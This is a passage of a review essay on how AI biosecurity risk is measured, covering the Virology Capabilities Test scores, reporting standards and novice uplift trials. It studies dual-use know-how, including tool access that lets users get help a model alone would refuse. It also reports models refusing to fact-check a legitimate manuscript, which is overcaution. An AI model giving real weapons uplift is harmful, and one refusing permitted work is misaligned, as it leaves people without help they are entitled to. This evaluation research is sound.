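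An agent can also direct people. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system of language-model agents that helped junior researchers plan and successfully carry out gene-editing experiments. One of the main limits on helping novices is that they don't know what to ask, and this matters less when they can follow an agent's instructions. They still have to do the work, though, and they may refuse if they realize what it is for. A test that scored only the agent's plan would not account for either of these limits. An uplift trial in which participants only asked a chatbot questions might not capture the effect of an agent directing the work.

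In a third arrangement, a coding agent runs scientific software or laboratory equipment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that general-purpose agents can now operate specialised biological tools, which makes it easier for people with less skill to use them. Chan and colleagues add that connecting a model to tools can make it more capable and may let users get help that the model alone would refuse to give. They recommend testing the whole system, including whether someone can interrupt it.

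Such systems need the safeguards for both routes. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that a physical interlock on a laboratory machine cannot prevent a model from releasing harmful information. A filter on conversations may also fail to recognize a dangerous series of instructions to a machine. Chan and colleagues want agents to have only the permissions they need and to get human approval before any safety-critical action. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes an independent check on any genetic sequence that an agent sends to a remote laboratory for synthesis.

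### Whether coding skill raises every risk

If a coding agent can run other software, better coding could increase the danger in every domain. Much of the work in biology, chemistry and engineering already happens on computers, and programs control a growing share of laboratory equipment. A developer could remove dangerous biology from a model's training data and still produce an agent that can install and run a specialised biological model. On this view, evaluators should repeat their tests in all domains after a jump in general coding ability, even if the model has learned no new biology.

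There is already some evidence for this in biology. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks using biological software and laboratory automation, found that agents matched or exceeded its expert baseline. In one laboratory check, code written by a model successfully ran a liquid-handling robot.

The usual reply is that physical steps still limit what anyone can do in biology. Suppose, for illustration, that five of the 20 steps in the earlier example are manual, and that a novice gets each of them right 70 per cent of the time. Even if software did the other 15 perfectly, the novice would succeed only about 17 per cent of the time. If good advice raised the success rate on each manual step to 80 per cent, the overall rate would almost double, to about 33 per cent. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks, and that practical know-how and physical execution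 remain substantial barriers.

Automation has not removed those barriers either. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) found that coding agents could usually find the instruments and take measurements, but often failed to work out the correct physical quantity from the data. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports that existing agents fall short of what truly autonomous laboratory work would require.

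Researchers disagree about how long the physical steps will hold people back. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined individual can sometimes acquire such skill, but a single success is little evidence of how often people fail, and making an explosive is different from growing a virus.

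Trained people who already have laboratories face fewer of these physical obstacles. Automated laboratories that accept remote orders could also lower them for people who lack the skill, by doing the manual work. Much would then depend on how carefully those laboratories screen customers and their orders.

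## Written tests of knowledge and problem-solving

A model can help with a difficult task only if it knows something useful about the task. Written tests check for that knowledge directly, without a user or laboratory. In biology, they are a very common kind of dangerous-capability evaluation. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that such tests made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Earlier question sets such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) mostly tested textbook knowledge, and leading models had largely saturated them by mid-2025.

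### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder than those earlier sets and closer to laboratory practice. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, built it to measure how well a model can help when an experiment goes wrong. Each question describes a situation in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and asks what the problem is or what to do next. The test covers methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, but leaves out general cell biology and a small amount of virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

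SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions to the test from their own laboratory experience. All of them had done at least a year of graduate-level research, and the average was almost six years. Other experts then reviewed and edited the questions under double-blind conditions. SecureBio also dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which makes the test more relevant to marginal risk. The final test has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

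To set a baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions in the specialities they had named. Even with internet access, the virologists averaged 22.1 per cent.

That is surprisingly low for experts in their own fields, and the marking probably explains part of it. In the format SecureBio recommends, several of the listed answers can be correct, and a test taker scores only by picking exactly the right set. If each question listed five statements, and an expert judged each one correctly 74 per cent of the time with independent errors, the expert would get all five right only about 22 per cent of the time. On the same assumptions, a model would need to judge about 91 per cent of the statements correctly to score 61 per cent. Five statements is only an illustration, but the example shows that strict marking can make a moderate difference in knowledge look very large.

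SecureBio offers another explanation. Each official answer is a consensus among a few virologists, and individual experts were worse than expected at identifying it. Models are trained on the work of many specialists, so they may be better at predicting what a group of them would say. This is still useful to someone who is stuck, because researchers often solve such problems by asking several colleagues. But because answers are scored against the consensus, a model gets no credit for being right when the experts are wrong. SecureBio found a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the official answers, and those cases will matter more as scores rise.

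One way around this problem is to use experimental results as the answers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics that were not yet public, so the model can't have seen the answers in its training data, and no panel has to agree on them. With only 21 results, though, luck could greatly affect the score.

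SecureBio has three other written tests that it has not published, according to its *2025 in Review*. Keeping a test private similarly protects the answers from leaking and lets its writers ask about more dangerous subjects, but outside scientists can't check whether the questions are good. SecureBio suggests sharing private tests with independent auditors, which helps, though everyone else must still rely on the auditors' judgment.

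### What models have scored

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on the test. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the whole test and outscored 94 per cent of the virologists on the questions each had answered. A year later, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52 per cent and beat every expert who had taken the test.

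The latest result comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. The report's expert baseline is 21.6 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61 per cent on a revised version of the test that makes it harder to find answers through shortcuts, such as patterns in how the questions are written. This suggests that skill at taking tests explains little of the result.

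Astra's scores on SecureBio's other tests moved in both directions.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 score, April 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology | 52.0% | About 3 points higher |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on pathogens that experts consider most open to misuse | 64.7% | Slightly higher |
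| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | Lower |
| World-Class Biology | Rare knowledge that only a handful of top experts have | 53.2% | Lower |

SecureBio concluded that Astra remains highly capable but is not a step change in biological capability. That seems fair, since the scores moved only slightly and in both directions. World-Class Biology has only 96 questions, so a few answers either way can shift the score by several points. But SecureBio also warns, about such tests in general, that models' usefulness can jump suddenly even while their scores rise steadily. Coding agents, for example, spread very quickly once they were good enough for much real software work. Nobody knows what score would mark such a jump in biology, or whether models have already passed it.

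The expert baselines also vary in quality. SecureBio often gives each expert only some of the questions, so a few experts' scores are based on very few answers. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered just two questions in their own field.

#### Questions the model refuses

SecureBio excludes refused answers when it calculates these scores, because a refusal reveals little about what the model knows. This works well when refusals are rare, but it can be misleading when they are common. If a model refuses 35 per cent of a test and gets 70 per cent of the rest right, its reported score is 70 per cent. Had it answered everything, its score could have been anywhere from 45.5 to 80.5 per cent, depending on how it did on the questions it refused. If it refused 90 per cent of the test and still got 70 per cent of the rest right, the range would be 7 to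 97 per cent.

Models sometimes refuse a large share of a test's questions. In the GPT-5.5 assessment, two models scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the test of human pathogens, but GPT-5.4 had refused 35 per cent of the questions and Claude Opus 4 had refused more than 90 per cent. SecureBio marks such results on its charts, which is sensible because a model probably refuses the most dangerous questions first, and the remaining ones may be easier or harder than average. The problem seems small for Astra's virology score, since four versions of the model with different safeguards all scored between about 59 and 62 per cent.

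A score that excludes refusals is also a poor guide to what an ordinary user would get, because the public version has filters that may block the same questions.

#### Which questions are still informative

As models improve, an average score across a whole test becomes less useful, because it includes many questions that every leading model gets right. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used a statistical method called item response theory to deal with this. The method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

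1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

where *a* is the test taker's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty.

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, it has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. A model one unit better has a 73 per cent chance, so the question separates the two models well. On a question three units easier, their chances are about 95 and 98 per cent, so evaluators would need many such questions to tell the models apart.

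Ellison and colleagues found that many of the tasks in biology benchmarks no longer distinguish between models, but some difficult ones still do. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks, although the link between those tasks and actual danger is a theory. An overall average could easily hide these gains, since a large improvement on a few hard questions barely changes it.

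### From a right answer to a real attempt

Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that evaluators should treat a test as an experiment and claim only what it measured. For example, choosing the right answer from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. A model that can spot errors planted in a published laboratory method may also be unable to help a user whose own experiment has failed. The two skills probably overlap, but the test measures only the first. Ho and Berg add that someone who wanted to use a published method could just look up the correct version.

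The VCT avoids the problem of planted errors, because its questions come from difficulties that virologists have actually had. But before the model receives a question, an expert has already noticed that something is wrong, picked out the relevant details and described them clearly. A layperson might not manage any of this, and might then get a worse answer from the same model.

SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where they get stuck, and that the VCT focuses on the problems virologists think people are least likely to solve without experienced help. This is a good reason to test those problems, but it assumes that beginners will recognize and describe them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give some reason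 to doubt this, at least for older models. They examined conversations from a laboratory trial and found that mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do. Knowing what to ask will matter less if this trend continues.

The user also has to act on the answer. A model that scores 61 per cent gets 39 per cent of the questions wrong. A beginner has no answer key to check its answers against and could waste weeks of work following bad advice.

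SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that even perfect advice leaves the physical obstacles in place. A written test also can't measure skills that people learn only through practice. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of these skills, since expert virologists don't seem to rank them far above other obstacles. They also point out that many people already have access to laboratories.

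Finally, people may not use a capability even after a test shows that a model has it. After the VCT was finished, SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using a language model in their work. That was when these results were new, and it has probably changed.

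### The case for written tests

Critics therefore ask why evaluators bother with written tests at all, when a trial in a real laboratory would come much closer to the question. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* answers by ranking the kinds of evidence about biological risk from weakest to strongest:

1. Theoretical arguments, including interviews with experts and forecasts.
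2. Tests of the model alone, which include written tests, expert probing and agent tasks on a computer.
3. Trials that measure whether people do better at real laboratory work with AI.
4. Actual attacks or near misses in which AI played a part.

SecureBio agrees that trials are more convincing than written tests, but defends the tests mostly on cost. Developing a benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that, whereas a trial large enough to give a reliable answer costs millions. Tests are also much faster. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. Researchers might repeat a large trial once a year, but developers will release several new models in that time. Relying on trials alone would mean having no current evidence about most models.

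SecureBio also argues that written tests can help rule out a capability if testers have tried hard to draw it out. Ho and Berg make the same point and add that a high score is much harder to interpret than a low one. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model could contribute to a catastrophe, which is far worse than the unnecessary restrictions that result from treating a safe model as dangerous.

However, this argument is now much weaker for the leading models. An obvious cut-off for ruling out a dangerous capability is the score of human experts, and these models passed it on the VCT long ago. The test can still help to clear smaller or older models. For the leading ones, a rule-out now needs harder questions or a different kind of evidence. Knowing only that a model scores better than experts gives developers little help in deciding what to do next.

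SecureBio's most promising idea is to calibrate written tests against trials. Medical researchers do something similar when they use an easily measured immune response to estimate how well a vaccine will protect people. If a trial recorded where participants got stuck and what the model told them, researchers could look for test questions that predict where participants succeed or fail. They could then use the test to estimate how much a new model would help, without running the trial again.

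This would make written tests much more valuable, but it is still mostly a plan. SecureBio considers only one laboratory trial so far large enough to count, and a single trial can't show how real-world help changes as test scores rise. That would take trials of models with clearly different scores. Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison of advice from old and new models is a useful first step. SecureBio is not a neutral judge, since it builds such tests, but it openly says that researchers poorly understand the link between test performance and potential for harm.

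*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) draws on hundreds of papers to examine what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence. The papers reviewed include benchmarks, trials with people, studies of how well companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, and experiments on removing dangerous knowledge from models.

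A simple calculation shows why an estimate of risk needs a wide range of evidence. Suppose better advice raises an attacker's chance of solving the technical problems from 20 to 60 per cent. If the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of overcoming every other obstacle, the overall chance of success rises from 1 to 3 per cent. If that chance is 50 per cent, the overall chance rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The absolute increase is ten times as large, even though the model and its test score are the same. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how many people try and how much harm a success would do.

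Turner also encountered a difference between the knowledge models have and the help they will give users. Turner used AI agents to fact-check the manuscript of the review, but nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner eventually did the checking by hand.

### What readers of company reports need to know

Readers outside a company usually see only the scores it chooses to publish, and they can't judge a score without knowing how the company produced it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for this purpose in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM applies to chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

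- **Relevance to a threat:** which capability and threat model the test concerns, and what scores would count as evidence for or against danger.
- **Construction and marking:** how many questions there are, what form the answers take, and who wrote and checked the official answers.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, and what the testers did to get its best performance.
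- **Results:** the average or best scores, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs.
- **Baseline:** who the human participants were, how they did and under what conditions, or why there were none.
- **Interpretation:** what the company concluded, what would have changed its mind, and how long its staff had to consider the results before release.

A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Companies can leave out dangerous details if they show them to an independent body that confirms this in the report. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could get full marks for a clear account of a bad test, or of a dangerous model. Readers could at least see that the test was bad.

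OpenAI's report on o3 shows how much a missing detail can matter. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* explains that OpenAI used a version of the VCT in which the model picks one correct answer. On that version, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59 per cent, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio tested them in its harder format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The easier version may have been saturated. A reader could also compare the 59 per cent with Astra's 61 and wrongly conclude that models had barely improved since.

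Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When the researchers added expert baselines from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three, although the virology experts had taken the harder version of their test. Those results would worry most readers more than a modest improvement on the previous model. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test with 33 questions on biological weapons but didn't include a sample question, even a redacted one, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or solve problems.

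No report met more than about half of the applicable criteria on any single test, even counting those it only partly met. Seven of the 23 criteria in the comparison went unmet in all three reports, but the other 16 were at least partly met in at least one, which suggests that companies could improve a lot just by copying each other. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the companies were not ignoring a standard they knew about. Three people who helped write STREAM made the comparison, and some of the scoring took judgement, though they gave the companies a chance to object. They picked companies that were already among the most open, so reporting across the industry was probably worse.

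Canada's industry department, ISED, gives similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which it published with contributions from several national AI institutes. It asks evaluators to state a test's purpose, methods and uncertainties.

STREAM does not yet fully cover expert probing or trials with people, and reports on these can be just as hard to interpret. Ho and Berg give an example from the Claude Opus 4 report. Anthropic said one trial would indicate significant additional risk if participants with the model scored five times as high as those with only the internet. The internet group scored 25 per cent, so the threshold seemed to be 125 per cent, and the report did not give the highest possible score.

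## Controlled trials of people with and without AI

In an uplift trial, the organisers recruit people who resemble the actor in a threat model, usually novices, and randomly assign them to work with either a model and the internet or the internet alone. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average. If people chose their own group, the more motivated or skilled might all choose the model, and their success would look like uplift. In a small trial, one group can still end up with most of the talented people by chance.

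Both groups attempt the same harmless proxy task, and the graders don't know which group produced each piece of work, so their opinions of AI can't affect the marks. The participants do know whether they have a model, which might make some of them try harder or give up sooner.

Organisers report the difference between the groups as a risk ratio or an odds ratio, which are easy to confuse. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 20 of 100 succeed with it. The risk ratio divides the success rate with the model by the rate without it, which gives 2. The odds ratio divides the odds of success with the model (20 to 80) by the odds without it (10 to 90), which gives 2.25. The two ratios are close when few people succeed but can be far apart when many do.

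### The first trials

OpenAI and RAND, an American research institute, published trials in January 2024. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, gave half of each group GPT-4, and asked everyone to answer questions about creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

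*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND trial in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with a model and some without. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, with a p-value of 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time.

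These trials were too small to rule out a moderate effect, and they tested models from 2023. The models RAND's teams used also had ordinary safeguards and sometimes refused to answer. Later organisers have recruited more people and removed some of the safeguards, and a few have tested laboratory work instead of written work.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. In one group, 77 participants could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous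 biology. The other 76 had only the internet.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers told them what to achieve, but they had to find a method themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could not email or message anyone for help.

The trial had five tasks. Three of them, the "core" tasks, together represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus used was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before passing them to the graders. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success before the trial began. They loosened the success criterion for one task after the trial ended, but before learning who was in which group, so they could not have used the change to favour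 either group.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row is the main result. Four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks, a risk ratio of 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter of what it is without them, and also with models multiplying it by 2.6, to about 17 per cent.

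Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have detected the change only 36 per cent of the time. It would have detected a tripling of the odds 73 per cent of the time. The trial is better evidence against very large effects. A fivefold increase, which Anthropic had used as a warning sign in its own trial of Claude Opus 4, is well outside the interval.

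Luck also mattered because success was concentrated in a few people. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production had completed all three core tasks. If success at one of those two had been independent of success at the other, about 3 per cent of the group with models and 2 per cent of the other group would have completed all three. The actual rates were higher in both groups, which suggests that some participants were good at all the tasks. Only nine participants completed all three, so the results depended heavily on which group each of them happened to be in.

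#### Signs of a smaller benefit

The secondary results favour the models more. People with models did better on four of the five tasks. On cell culture they also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The difference in cell culture success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but the models might have influenced attendance, so that comparison is less reliable.

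Hong and colleagues also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models reached the step than of the group without. They then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. A modest benefit still seems more likely to me than none, because nearly all the small differences favour the group with models.

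#### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12 per cent success without models and 27 per cent with them. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8 and 16 per cent, but they also overestimated the models.

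The forecasters then reconsidered the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with models and 5 per cent without, they raised it to 0.7 per cent. They seem to have treated the trial as relevant but limited evidence, since even a fivefold uplift only about doubled their estimate.

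### A smaller laboratory trial and trials on paper

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure, five with OpenAI's o1 and five with only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it succeeded. If the model had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what people could do without that help.

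The pilot is more useful for what the organisers observed. They first tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound, but its instructions often included pressing a red button that didn't exist. The version of o1 in the main test didn't seem to have this problem, but participants complained that reading its long answers slowed their work.

Trials on a computer or on paper have found larger effects. Zhang and colleagues found that models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. That is an increase by a factor of about 3.4, while their headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On a set of long virology tasks, however, people with models scored 0.534 and people without them scored 0.582, which was not a significant difference.

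The UK AI Security Institute found that novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan. How much more likely this made them to succeed depends on how many people succeeded without the model. If 10 per cent did, then 34 per cent would succeed with it, or 3.4 times as many. If 40 per cent did, then 76 per cent would succeed with it, which is less than twice as many. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described the result as making success "almost five times more likely", which would be roughly right only if very few people succeeded without the model.

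Transformer also quotes the UK AI Security Institute as saying that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This matters for threat models, but measuring uplift also requires knowing how people do without the model. The institute says it hopes to publish more of its research on how using models affects laboratory work.

In Anthropic's 2025 written-plan trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to a comparison of trials by Gupta and colleagues. The internet group scored 25 per cent, so the Opus 4 group scored about 63 per cent. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Opus 4 with stronger protections. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise company trials, including Anthropic's, for having too few participants, so these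 ratios are probably imprecise. Anthropic had said that even the best plan in a trial of an earlier model contained mistakes that would make it fail in reality.

### Why plans and laboratory work give different answers

Chance probably explains only part of the gap, because the two intervals barely overlap. The interval in Hong and colleagues' trial ends at about three times the odds of success, and the UK institute's starts at 2.8. The tasks also differed, so there is no reason to expect the same number from both.

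One difference is that some written-plan trials give partial credit. A plan can score 63 per cent and still be useless if the missing part is essential, whereas a laboratory experiment usually fails if one essential step is wrong. This fits the laboratory evidence quite well, since Hong and colleagues also found more signs of uplift when they counted the steps people had reached. But partial credit can't explain the UK result, which depended on whether graders judged the whole plan feasible.

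Graders may also be too generous to plans that nobody carries out. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning for routine genetic work, GPT-6 Astra passed only 27 per cent of the tasks that asked for a full laboratory method. The failed plans typically looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew what the experiment needed could see the mistakes. Expert graders should catch many of these mistakes, but a novice following the plan would not. Some failures were only gaps in the write-up, so the score somewhat understates what the model knew.

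Many people think the main explanation is that novices lack practical skill, or tacit knowledge, but the evidence is mixed. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. However, more than half of the novices without AI managed cell culture, which experts had expected to depend heavily on this kind of skill. It was also the task on which models seemed to help most. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience as a protection. The cell culture result supports this, but the low success rates on the other two core tasks suggest that something still stopped most people.

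For DNA assembly, bad advice was a large part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed the records of the 77 participants who had access to AI models. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose materials and a method. A model should be able to help with that choice because it requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people as having asked for the right materials, but many had asked for several things at once and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

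Among people with a workable plan, about 41 per cent succeeded at the manual part, far above the 16 per cent success rate for the whole group. The 41 per cent figure may overstate what a typical novice could do, because people who chose correctly were probably more careful in general. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

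Participants may also have failed to get right answers that the models had. Four in ten of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. But Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that usage doesn't matter, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

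Given the reanalysis, I think unreliable advice explains more of the disappointing laboratory result than it first appeared to, and lack of manual skill explains less. If so, the same trial with current models should show more uplift, particularly in DNA assembly. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected only a small change, with median forecasts of 7 per cent success with models in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030, but they made those forecasts before the reanalysis.

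### Disputes over design

Researchers don't agree on who counts as a novice. Hong and colleagues limited participants' hands-on experience but accepted biology students. The Los Alamos volunteers had no laboratory experience, but people who work at a national laboratory are not typical of the public. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, Gupta and colleagues require at least one relevant university course and exclude anyone who has finished a degree in the field. Their definition is probably closest to the "basic technical background" in company thresholds. A trial with complete beginners could miss uplift for people with slightly more preparation.

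Some critics think novices are the wrong group to test, because people with training are likely to reach a dangerous level first. METR (2026), in a commentary by a researcher who co-authored the 153-person trial, agrees that trials with experts are essential but explains that they are harder to run. Novel work is difficult to grade, experts are harder to recruit, and the research needs stricter oversight because the experts might discover something dangerous. METR wants researchers to start piloting such trials now.

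Training in how to use the model is also disputed. Everyone in the 153-person trial had a four-hour introduction to AI before learning which group they were in. This kept the groups equal, but four hours may be too little to learn how to get good advice on unfamiliar work. A determined attacker could practise for months, and other people might build tools that make a model easier to use. More training would bring a trial closer to the worst case but make participants less like ordinary novices.

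The control group is becoming harder to define. Hong and colleagues had to block AI websites and the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI to help them study, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions. A trial that keeps AI from the control group measures the total effect of AI, but not what a new model adds for people who already use an older one, which is now the more realistic comparison.

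One company, Reflection, tested whether its new model helped novices write a plan for a virology task more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that the sample was small, with one extreme score. It nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a comparison between two models can show which one helps more, but both could help a great deal and still help equally.

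Even a well-run trial differs from a real attempt. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, which made success easier. They also stopped participants from studying at home, asking anyone for help or continuing after eight weeks, which made it harder. These choices affected both groups, so it isn't clear whether they made the measured uplift too high or too low.

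Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that statistical tests suit this kind of research. They argue that people vary so much in ability and motivation that organisers should concentrate on recording in detail how a model helps and where people fail. They also recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because if most of the control group succeeds, the trial has little room to show uplift. The 153-person trial had the opposite problem, since so few people in either group finished. Detailed records of that trial made the later reanalysis possible. But watching ten people closely can't show how common an effect is, and developers need some idea of its size to make decisions.

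#### Cost and speed

The 153-person trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. METR argues that money is less of an obstacle than people assume, citing its estimates of $0.4 million to build the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. Finding people who can organise a trial is harder. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are there.

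A more serious problem is that these trials take too long. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while the trial was running, and participants received two new ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in its last few weeks. When the results appeared in February 2026, they were already about an earlier generation of models.

METR suggests running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model. It accepts that this works only if a company can tighten safeguards after release. A developer that has published a model's files can't take them back if a trial later shows uplift.

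Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a regression, which uses data from past trials to estimate how much weight to give each score. Researchers would then need new trials only for spot checks or when the prediction was worrying. Like SecureBio's plan to calibrate written tests against trials, this requires more trials than exist so far, and those trials would have to use similar participants and tasks.

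### When a trial shows that a threshold has been passed

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, so uplift research should put more emphasis on avoiding misses, whereas most research puts more on avoiding false alarms. They want trials large enough to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Because a small trial can easily miss a real effect, organisers who find no significant difference should also run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is small enough to fall within limits chosen in advance.

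The difficulty is choosing the smallest effect that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold uplift as an example. In the 153-person trial, that would have meant a rise from 6.6 to 33 per cent, but many people would worry about a much smaller rise.

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, published a more specific set of criteria in July 2026. Their design has three groups, which write plans for an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties:

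- One group writes a plan without the model, then revises it with the model on a second day.
- One group writes a plan without the model and stops.
- One group writes a plan with the model from the start.

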